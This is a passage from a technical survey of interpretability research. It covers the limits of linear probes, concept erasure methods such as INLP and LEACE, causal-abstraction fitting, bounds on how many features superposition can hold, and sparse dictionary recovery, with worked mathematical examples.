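The short version of the theorem allows any number of active features up to $k$, but this readout needs a stronger condition. If a third feature is also on, the average falls from 0.234 to 0.169, so the rescaled readout gives 0.72 instead of 1. The detailed proof therefore assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length, which here means nearly the same number of active features. A corollary drops this assumption by adding two layers that equalise the lengths.

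Nobody trained this layer to compute ANDs, and no later layer needs to use them. The same is true of exclusive-ors, which a linear probe can also read because $a\oplus b=a+b-2ab$ is a linear combination of the two features and their AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a 2024 observation that probes can read exclusive-ors of arbitrary concepts from language models.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* compared trained layers with random ones in 13 image classifiers. For each convolutional layer, the researchers fitted a probe, a linear decoder, to reconstruct the small patches of input that the layer processes instead of to predict a concept. They then replaced the layer's weights with random ones and fitted a new decoder using the same patches.

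In 10 of the 13 classifiers, the decoder on average recovered less of the input from the trained layers than from the random ones. The average difference in the share of variance recovered (trained minus random) ranged from $-0.103$ in AlexNet to $+0.039$ in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In several classifiers the difference was smaller than 0.01 in either direction, which is within the variation between decoders. Training does change the layers, but some of its effects on recovery offset others. Giving a random layer the trained layer's singular vectors (the directions it treats separately) usually raised recovery, while matching how often the trained neurons were active lowered it.

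Because the earlier layers stayed trained, they still affected the patches. The decoder recovered 98% of the variance in the last layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, but only 75% in one trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between these two networks was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. A researcher who probed only the trained layers might have wrongly attributed the gap to what those layers had learned rather than to their inputs.

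### Probes that read the wrong features

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers often remove the direction a probe found and check whether the network's performance drops. This assumes that the probe found the right direction. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may find the wrong one, even in very favourable conditions.

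They assume that the activations split neatly into coordinates that depend on the concept and coordinates that serve the network's main task. They also assume that a linear probe can achieve perfect accuracy using the concept coordinates alone. The probe they study maximises the margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example, as logistic regression does on separable data if training continues forever. Among probes that use only the concept coordinates, one has the largest margin, and the result depends on the examples nearest that probe's boundary. If the task coordinates can linearly separate the concept's two values on those examples, the max-margin probe trained on all the coordinates always gives the task coordinates some weight. With only one concept coordinate, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

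An example with one concept coordinate $c$ and one task coordinate $t$ shows why. Let the concept's label be $+1$ or $-1$, with activations

$$+1:\ (c,t)=(1,1)\text{ or }(3,-1),\qquad -1:\ (c,t)=(-1,-1)\text{ or }(-3,1).$$

The sign of $c$ always gives the correct label, and a probe that reads only $c$ has a margin of 1. A probe with equal weights on $c$ and $t$ has a margin of $\sqrt2$, the largest possible. This is true no matter how rare the examples near the boundary are. If they make up only 1% of the data, $t$ has the opposite sign to the label in the other 99%, yet the probe with the largest margin still gives $t$ a positive weight.

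Iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes a concept by deleting the direction a probe uses, fitting a new probe and repeating. In the example, the first step deletes the direction $(1,1)$, which sends $(c,t)$ to

$$\Big(\frac{c-t}2,\ \frac{t-c}2\Big).$$

A task classifier that used only $t$ now receives $(t-c)/2$ instead, so its output also depends on the concept. The concept can still be recovered, because $(3,-1)$ becomes $(2,-2)$ and $(-3,1)$ becomes $(-2,2)$. A second step deletes the remaining direction and leaves nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first step does damage that later steps can't undo, and that enough steps can destroy all the information in the activations.

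They also tested INLP on classifiers that were known not to use the concept, because it had the same value in all their training examples. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Removing the concept should not have changed accuracy, but whenever the task and the concept were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, it fell below 60%. In amnesic probing, such a drop is taken as evidence that the classifier uses the concept, which would have been the wrong conclusion each time.

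Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. On an artificial text task, the researchers stopped removing the concept as soon as accuracy began to drop. At one level of correlation, changing the concept in the text still changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than before the removal. These experiments used ordinary training on a RoBERTa language model or on word vectors, so the failure doesn't depend on the theorem's exact assumptions.

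### When no linear probe can succeed

Removal doesn't have to rely on a probe. *LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when a concept is out of reach of linear probes. For any distribution of activations with a finite mean, and any classes that each occur with positive probability, the following are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
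- The average activation vector is the same in every class.

A convex loss is one whose graph curves upward or is straight, such as the squared error or the logistic loss used to fit most probes. One direction of the proof takes a single step. Let the probe be $g(h)=b+Vh$ and the loss on class $z$ be $\ell(g,z)$. For a convex function, the average value is at least the value at the average, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(b+Vh,z)\,\big|\,z\big]\ \ge\ \ell\big(b+V\,\mathbb E[h\,|\,z],\,z\big).$$

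If every class has the same average activation, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction, so the probe can't do better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference has lower logistic loss than the best constant prediction.

The method also called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean square. For two classes whose average activations differ by $v$, it computes

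$$r(h)=h-\frac{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\,v,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, here assumed invertible. If the four points in the earlier example are equally common, the class averages are $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, and LEACE turns $(c,t)$ into $(-t,t)$. The task coordinate is unchanged, and the two classes now have identical distributions, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. INLP damaged the task coordinate on the same data because it relied on the max-margin probe.

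The theorem is about class averages, so it doesn't rule out nonlinear readouts. Suppose the activation $h$ is $+2$ or $-2$ for one class and $+1$ or $-1$ for the other, each equally often. Both classes average zero, so the activations already meet the theorem's condition and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But a probe that reads $|h|$ identifies the class every time, and a ReLU network needs only two neurons to compute $|h|$.

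Even a linear probe can achieve better-than-chance accuracy here. Predicting the first class whenever $h$ exceeds 1.5 is correct for half of the first class and all of the second. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy jumps at the threshold and so isn't a convex loss. A logistic probe trained to its optimum would still make a constant prediction. The paper's statement that LEACE prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept is true for convex losses but not for accuracy.

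### Concepts tied to the task

Equalizing the averages also causes a problem when the concept and the task are correlated. In the four-point example, suppose the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ make up three quarters of the data, so that $t$ usually agrees with the concept. LEACE then replaces $t$ with $0.75t-0.25c$, so, as before, a classifier that never used the concept begins to depend on it.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no method avoids this conflict. One of their applications is a hospital that shares numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. The two are strongly associated. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and $\pi_0$ the share among patients without one. Suppose an eraser makes tubes linearly unreadable among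 patients with the same diagnosis, so that the average activations $\mu_1$ (collapsed) and $\mu_0$ (not collapsed) don't depend on tubes. The averages for patients with and without tubes then differ by

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Since $\pi_1\neq\pi_0$, this is zero only if $\mu_1=\mu_0$, in which case no linear probe can read the diagnosis either. An eraser that hides tubes from linear probes across all patients must therefore either remove the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave tubes linearly readable within a diagnosis.

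In their X-ray experiments, He and colleagues found that after LEACE, attackers who saw only the erased activations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. This might have passed the usual audit, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The same kind of leak appeared in all four vision models tested on photographs of faces, and the gap between the usual audit and the within-group audit grew as the task and concept became more strongly associated. Their own method, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear readouts had lost under LEACE, but it doesn't hide what can be inferred about tubes from the diagnosis itself.

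A drop in performance after erasing a concept doesn't prove that the network used the concept, even if the erasure is mathematically exact. The erasure may have removed part of a task signal that was only correlated with the concept.

### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Another way to test whether a network uses a property, called causal abstraction, is to swap the property instead of removing it. For example, a language model should complete the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One algorithm for this task checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers run the network on two prompts and copy the activations that supposedly hold the result of the check from one run into the other. The intervention counts as a success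 if the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

Usually no single neuron holds the variable, so researchers first transform the activations with an invertible map and swap some of the new coordinates. Most studies use rotations, which assume that a linear direction or subspace represents the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens without that restriction. For every network and every algorithm that meet five assumptions, some map makes all such interventions succeed. The assumptions are:

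1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. From every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that solves the task with the same outputs as the network, though it may compute them in a completely different way.

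The proof uses a map that is a lookup table containing the algorithm. Since every input has its own activations, the map can identify the input, look up the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate. The spare coordinates keep enough information to identify the original input. After a swap, the inverse map looks up what the algorithm would now output and returns activations that make the later layers produce it. The network only has to preserve the information that distinguishes inputs and be able to produce each output. The researchers also prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct, which is the second assumption.

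Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. On the name task, an eight-layer nonlinear map had a success rate close to 100% at every stage of the largest model's training, including before training began. The model itself started to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Good maps also existed for the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because its fifth assumption fails for a network that can't do the task.

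The type of map also affected conclusions about where a network stores a variable. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggested that the variable was easier to find in the earlier layer. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

However, a perfect map can be hard to find. For another algorithm on that task, which stores a copy of the first input, the success rate stayed around 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the nonlinear maps were too small for this algorithm.

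### Many explanations of one tiny network

The problem the theorem exposes can also arise without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations without using trained nonlinear maps. They trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that compute exclusive-or perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total.

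They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 assignments that passed every swap test, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions.

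Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits there. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of the 3,209.

Some of these rival explanations are less contradictory than their number suggests. Researchers who say that a circuit works on its own are claiming that it is sufficient, and two circuits can both be sufficient if the network contains redundant parts. Duplicating a neuron adds possible explanations without changing the function, as with the free hidden layers of linear networks. But the claim that one of these circuits is *the* mechanism fails. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't rescue it, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

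### Do simple maps and new test cases help?

Defenders of these methods can reply that researchers should rule out maps that contain a lookup table. If researchers use only linear maps and test them on held-out interventions, success should depend on the network.

The Pythia results partly support this. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success rate rose roughly as the model's own ability did. But the linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the model answered correctly, so they may have supplied some of the solution. A linear map can also be large enough to overfit a modest set of interventions, since a rotation of 1,000 coordinates has about 500,000 adjustable numbers. And if a network represents a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear reading of their Pythia results, but say they can't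 justify it formally.

How much a test on new cases shows depends on how much they differ from the cases used for fitting. The nonlinear maps did well on held-out sentences even in untrained models, because the same names had appeared during fitting. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, the success rate was low. The usual method of holding out a random share of the data would not have revealed this failure.

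A simple probe that works on new data also does not show, without interventions, that the network uses what the probe reads. For example, ANDs can be read linearly from a random layer on every input the theorem permits, yet the network need not use any of them. Interventions have a related weakness. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether swapping activations can influence the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. The method's defenders replied that the explanation still predicts and controls the network's behaviour.

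This defence seems right if the goal is prediction and control. If a fixed, simple map correctly predicts the effect of interventions on new names, that is a real fact about the network, even if other maps predict the same effects. It is weaker evidence that the network runs one particular algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations that passed every swap test.

It also helps to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search finds an equally good map there, the original map's success is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm. The eight-layer maps fail this comparison on the name task.

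## How many features can be read from one layer?

Both successful and failed probes can mislead, because the result depends on the kind of readout as well as on the layer. For a given kind of readout, theorems bound how many features can be read from a layer of width $m$. They all assume the feature directions are known, and finding unknown directions is a separate problem.

### Two features in one dimension

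Take again the layer $h=f_1-f_2$, with each feature independently on with probability $p$. The ReLU readout of $f_1$ is wrong, by 1, only when both features are on, so its mean squared error is $p^2$. The variance of $f_1$ is $p(1-p)$, so the readout explains a share

$$1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)}=1-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A linear readout has the form $a+bh$. If each feature has variance $v$, then $\operatorname{Cov}(f_1,h)=v$ and $\operatorname{Var}(h)=2v$, so the best linear readout explains

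$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f_1,h)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f_1)\operatorname{Var}(h)}=\frac{v^2}{2v^2}=\frac12 .$$

The probability $p$ cancels, so making the features rarer doesn't improve the linear readout. At $p=0.05$, the ReLU readout explains 94.7% of the variance and the best linear readout, $0.05+h/2$, explains 50%. A linear readout of $h$ always responds as strongly to $f_2$ as to $f_1$, so the best one gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only $f_1$ is on, and $-0.45$ instead of 0 when only $f_2$ is on.

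The 50% score is low partly because of the measure used, so it can make the layer's representation of the feature look weaker than it is. If a researcher instead counts $f_1$ as on whenever $h>\tfrac12$, the answer is wrong only when both features are on, which happens once in 400 inputs.

The shortfall can be much larger when there are more features. For $d$ uncorrelated features of equal variance in $m$ dimensions, a bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that linear readouts explain at most $m/d$ of the variance on average. With a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the limit is 1%, even if nonlinear readouts could recover the features. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

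### When do trained networks share dimensions?

In the example, the two features have opposite directions by design. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training produces such arrangements. Its networks compress $d$ features into $m$ numbers and reconstruct them as $\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top Wf+b)$. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance the researchers assign to each feature.

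One experiment compared networks with and without a ReLU. Each had five dimensions for 20 features, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network without the ReLU always stored the five most important features, in directions at right angles to each other. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. When features were active less often, it stored more of them, at first by giving pairs of less important features opposite directions.

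The ReLU makes this worthwhile because, as in the two-feature example, an opposite pair causes errors only when both features are active. In a linear network, every active feature disturbs the readings of all features it overlaps with, and storing extra features never lowers the total error.

For two on-or-off features in one dimension, we can calculate when sharing is better. Let $f_2$ be $r$ times as important as $f_1$, with $r\le1$. Dropping $f_2$ and always guessing its average costs $rp(1-p)$, while storing both as $f_1-f_2$ and reading them with a ReLU costs $(1+r)p^2$. Sharing is therefore better when

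$$p<\frac{r}{1+2r}.$$

The threshold is $\tfrac13$ for equally important features and $\tfrac1{12}$ when $r=0.1$. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison for their own features and also trained ten networks at each setting. In both the comparison and the trained networks, small changes in rarity or importance could abruptly switch the best arrangement between ignoring the second feature, having it share the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension.

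With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)^2}.$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* defines a feature's dimensionality as the fraction of a dimension it gets. This fraction is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, $\tfrac12$ for each feature in an opposite pair, $\tfrac23$ in a triangle and $\tfrac25$ in a pentagon. The paper says that some of this geometry is probably peculiar to its toy model.

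### A threshold for sharing

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for sharing in a different model. The model's neurons square their inputs, and its target is a weighted sum of squared features. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Whether sharing helps depends on the features' fourth moment, $\kappa=\mathbb E[f_i^4]$, which is large for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

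The case of two equally important features and one neuron shows where the threshold comes from. The target is $f_1^2+f_2^2$ and the neuron computes $(af_1+bf_2)^2$ plus a constant. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

$$(\kappa-1)\big[(a^2-1)^2+(b^2-1)^2\big]+4a^2b^2 .$$

The first term is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second comes from the unwanted product $f_1f_2$. Using the neuron for one feature ($a=1$, $b=0$) gives a total error of $\kappa-1$. The best equal split has $a^2=b^2=(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ and gives a total error of $4(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, which is lower exactly when $\kappa>3$.

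The value 3 is the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and uniform over a symmetric range when active, has $\kappa=9/(5p)$. So $\kappa$ is 36 at $p=0.05$ and is above 3 whenever $p<0.6$.

Scherlis and colleagues solve the model for any number of features. If $\kappa\le3$, the best solution gives each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. If $\kappa>3$, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions, while much more important ones still get their own and much less important ones get none. The exact threshold depends on the squared activation, but simulations with ReLU and another common activation function showed a similar pattern. The calculation identifies the best weights, but training may not find them.

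### One linear map for every sparse input

Sharing has a limit, because interference grows with the number of active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how wide a layer must be if a single linear map has to read every feature on every sparse input. They allow the best possible choice of feature directions $w_i$ and readout directions $v_i$. For every $f$ with at most $k$ non-zero values, all between $-1$ and 1, each reading must satisfy

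$$\big|v_i^\top Wf-f_i\big|<\varepsilon .$$

For fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order $k^2\log d$ is enough, and the width must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac dk .$$

The lower bound requires $\varepsilon>\sqrt{5k^3/d}$, which is mild when there are many features. For fixed $k$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, but doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the required width.

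The upper bound uses random directions. Each $w_i$ has $m$ entries, set to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ by coin flips, and also serves as the readout for its feature. The overlap between two directions is then an average of $m$ coin flips, so its size exceeds $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $d^2/2$ pairs, so some choice of directions keeps every overlap within $\mu$ once $m\ge4\ln d/\mu^2$. Setting $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ limits the combined interference from $k$ active features to $\varepsilon$, which gives

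$$m=\frac{4k^2\ln d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a million features with 20 active at once, this is about 88,000 dimensions, taking $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ so that each reading shows whether its feature is on or off.

The lower bound must hold for every possible choice of directions. Proving that a million directions must crowd together would not establish it, because features can still be read accurately when their directions are crowded. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which this is true even though all the feature directions are nearly parallel. Each readout only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions, and it can differ greatly from its own feature's direction.

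Their proof therefore uses the $d\times d$ matrix $V^\top W$, which contains the overlap of every readout with every feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most $m$. The argument has three steps:

1. By a theorem of Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if $m$ is too small, every group of about $d/(4k)$ features contains a pair whose overlap exceeds $\varepsilon/k$ in size.
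2. Draw a line between the two features in each such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, shows that there must be many lines. Some readout must therefore have overlaps of this size with at least $2k$ other features.
3. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign. Turning on those $k$ features, while leaving off the one being read, makes the reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

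Nearly the same argument applies to on-or-off features when the readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU therefore doesn't reduce the lower bound's order of growth. The ReLU did much better in the two-feature example because that comparison averaged over inputs, which rarely had both features on. The bound of Garg and colleagues is for readouts that must work on every combination of up to $k$ features, however rare.

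### Reading all the features together

A readout that considers the features jointly can manage with fewer dimensions. Basis pursuit searches through all the feature values that would produce the observed activation $h$ and chooses those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, proved in 2006 that this can recover every $k$-sparse $f$ exactly with a width of order

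$$k\log\frac dk .$$

The required width now grows in proportion to $k$ rather than roughly $k^2$.

Take three features in a plane, with directions $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,1)$ and $w_3=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and suppose only one is active at a time. Because $w_3$ is a combination of $w_1$ and $w_2$, a linear readout that is zero on both must also be zero on $w_3$. The best linear readout of $f_3$ therefore has a worst-case error of 0.41. Basis pursuit recovers all three features correctly. For example, if $h=(1,0)$, it selects $f=(1,0,0)$, whose absolute values sum to 1, over alternatives such as $(0,-1,\sqrt2)$, where the sum is 2.41.

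Random directions meet the guarantee's requirements with high probability, but a trained layer's directions would need to be checked. Even well-separated directions can fail. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, add up to zero, so the activation is the same whether all three features are equally on or all off, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

### Why typical inputs need less width

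Requiring success on every input also explains the $k^2$ for linear readouts. With random directions, two features overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$, with a random sign. In the worst case, $k$ overlaps all have the same sign and add up to about $k/\sqrt m$. Usually they partly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{k/m}$. Keeping the worst-case sum below $\varepsilon$ requires a width $m$ of order $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, while keeping the usual sum below $\varepsilon$ requires only order $k/\varepsilon^2$.

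Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a theorem. Fix any set of at most $k$ active features, then draw all the feature directions uniformly at random from the unit sphere. The features' values may have any distribution between $-1$ and 1 that is independent of the directions. Without noise, if each feature's own direction serves as its readout, all $d$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

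$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

For a million features with 20 active, $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=1\%$, this is about 3,060 dimensions, compared with 88,000 for the guarantee on every input. The rate of order $k\log d$ matches earlier work on hyperdimensional computing, which stores information in random high-dimensional vectors. Vompa extends it to features of varying strength and covers noise.

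The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. Garg and colleagues require one set of directions that works for every combination of active features. Vompa proves that almost all random sets of directions work for any given combination, but the sets that fail can differ between combinations. There are about $4\times10^{101}$ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so a set of directions could work for 99% of these combinations and still fail for about $4\times10^{99}$ of them.

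Someone who knows the directions can easily find a failure by picking a feature that is off and turning on the 20 features with the largest positive overlaps with it. In a random layer of 3,060 dimensions, those overlaps add up to a reading of about 1.6 instead of 0.

The average-case result is therefore relevant to ordinary inputs, while the worst-case bound matters if an adversary can choose which features are active. But the average-case theorem assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together. Training can violate this assumption when features are correlated, as they are in real data. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to language models remains speculative.

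### Storing features and computing new ones

Later layers must also compute new features from the stored ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features can take far more width than storing them. In their main task, the inputs are on-or-off features, at most two of which are on. The network must compute the AND of each pair in a chosen list of $d'$ pairs and store the results, in the order listed, along overlapping directions.

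For a fixed number of active features, storing $d'$ results takes a width of order only $\log d'$. But a network design that can compute any such list, given the right weights, needs a width of at least order

$$\sqrt{d'\log d'} .$$

A network with a fixed number of $m\times m$ layers and a fixed number of bits per weight can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ new features, although it could store exponentially many.

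The proof counts possible tasks. With the pairs fixed, they can be listed in $d'!$ orders, and each order gives a different function. Different functions need different weights, so the weights must distinguish all $d'!$ possibilities, which takes about $\log_2(d'!)$ bits. A few functions may have much shorter descriptions, but there are so few short strings that fewer than one function in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than $\log_2(d'!)$. (The published theorem omits this small allowance.) Allowing errors on a fixed share (below half) of a chosen set of test inputs changes only the constants.

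For a million ANDs, $\log_2(d'!)$ is about 18.5 million bits. A single square layer with 8-bit weights needs a width of at least 1,520 to hold that many bits. The random construction above can store a million features, with two active at a time, in 884 dimensions. For a trillion features, the storage width only doubles, but the minimum width for computing a trillion ANDs rises to about 2.2 million.

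Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. In the simplest case, each AND has its own small random set of neurons, and both of its inputs send a signal of 1 to that set. A bias of $-1$ and a ReLU then leave a signal only if both inputs are on. The sets overlap, which creates noise, so further steps average the noise down and remove the rest with a threshold. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need a different scheme. A width of order $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ is enough to compute any list of ANDs exactly, but the width must also grow by a factor exponential in the number of inputs allowed to be active.

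The random layer of Hänni and colleagues, from which linear probes can read every pairwise AND, doesn't break the lower bound. It always computes the same collection of ANDs, so its weights don't need to specify which ones to compute. The probes specify which AND to read, and their weights don't count towards the layer's width. Shi and colleagues caution against ranking the two widths as though they were for the same task.

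Training may not find efficient constructions like these. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each. An earlier network had seemed to share neurons among features even with squared error, but Bhagat and colleagues traced its advantage to a training target that unintentionally mixed the features linearly.

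### How long must a complete description be?

The counting argument also applies to explanations, because the proof allows the parameter string to be any text and allows any procedure for turning that text and an input into an output. A circuit diagram or written account that a reader could use to work out every output therefore has the same minimum length as the weights. For a million ANDs in a specified order, that minimum is about 2.3 megabytes for nearly every order. A list of the features stored in each layer wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out which inputs each new feature depends on.

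Some of this length comes from specifying the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, the bound is weaker. Specifying 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 inputs still takes at least 9 bits per AND, but specifying half of all the pairs takes only about 2.

The bound applies to most functions in a large family, but any particular function may still have a short description. For example, "every pair, in alphabetical order" completely describes one list, however long that list is. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is compatible with the bound because it allows an explanation to be about as long as the network's weights.

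No one knows whether a trained language model is more like a typical member of such a family or one of the exceptions. Adler and Shavit outline a possible argument based on shuffling the words of a training text. If training on sufficiently different shuffles always produced substantially different functions, the weights would need at least on the order of $r\log r$ bits for a text of $r$ words. They don't prove that premise, which concerns the range of functions an architecture can learn rather than the length of the best explanation for one trained model.

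## When can the true features be recovered from activations?

In a trained network nobody knows the feature directions, so feature recovery has to find them and the feature values together. Let $H$ be the $m\times n$ matrix whose columns are the activation vectors for $n$ inputs. The superposition model then becomes

$$H=WF .$$

The columns of the $m\times d$ matrix $W$, known as the dictionary, are the feature directions. Each column of $F$ contains the feature values for one input. Researchers see only $H$.

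Reordering or rescaling the features is harmless, but entirely different directions can sometimes explain the same activations equally well.

### Why sparse activity helps

Take two features in two dimensions, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values $f_1,f_2$ that are independent standard Gaussians. Now rotate the directions by 45° to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, and use the values

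$$f_1'=\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad f_2'=\frac{f_2-f_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions, and their values are independent standard Gaussians. If we rotate both directions by any angle and recompute the values to match, the activations are exactly the same and the new values are again independent standard Gaussians. We therefore can't tell which pair of directions is right, even with unlimited data. Superposition doesn't cause this ambiguity, since there are as many dimensions as features.

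If there are two features and only one is active at a time, the activations lie on two lines, which are the feature directions. If there are three features in three dimensions and any two can be active together, the activations fill three planes, one for each pair. The direction of feature 1 is then the line where the planes for $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ meet. But if features 1 and 2 only ever occurred together, with Gaussian values, the activations would determine the plane they share but not their directions within it. So features must be active in varied combinations, as well as only a few at a time.

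The argument can also work in superposition. If there are four features in three dimensions and two are active at a time, the activations lie on six planes, and each feature direction lies on three of them. For typical directions, the planes for $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ also meet in a line, but that line lies on no other plane, so it can't be a feature direction. An activation on that line still has two explanations, one using features 1 and 2 and the other using features 3 and 4. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the problem of identifying the dictionary from that of identifying the feature values once the dictionary is known. The values are unique if every set of up to $2k$ feature directions is linearly independent, because two explanations with $k$ active features each can differ in at most $2k$ features.

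Dictionary learning is older than SAEs. Olshausen and Field applied it to patches of photographs in 1996. In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright proved that an efficient algorithm can recover both $W$ and $F$ if a random sparse process generates $F$. Such theorems usually assume a particular distribution for the feature values, a known number of features, or both. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a 2023 result that assumes nothing about how the data arose but requires a different formulation of the learning problem.

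### A model of sparse activations

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a recovery guarantee for a way of training SAEs. They assume that $H=WF$ with no negative feature values, and they scale the values so that their squares add up to 1 for each input. They also require four conditions as $d$ grows:

1. At most $k$ features are active on any input, and $k$ stays fixed.
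2. The average value of a feature, when it is active, doesn't shrink towards zero.
3. For any two features, the share of the first one's occurrences in which the second is also active is far below $1/\sqrt d$.
4. The cosine similarity between any two directions tends to zero.

Under these conditions, averaging activations reveals the feature directions. If each other feature occurs at most occasionally with feature $i$, the average activation over the inputs containing feature $i$ points almost exactly along $w_i$.

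Chen and colleagues prove that data meeting these conditions have an essentially unique smallest dictionary. In any other decomposition that also meets the conditions, the directions fall into separate groups, and each true direction is close to a non-negative combination of one group. The definition allows groups because another decomposition might split one broad feature into several narrower ones. The result doesn't require knowing $d$ in advance.

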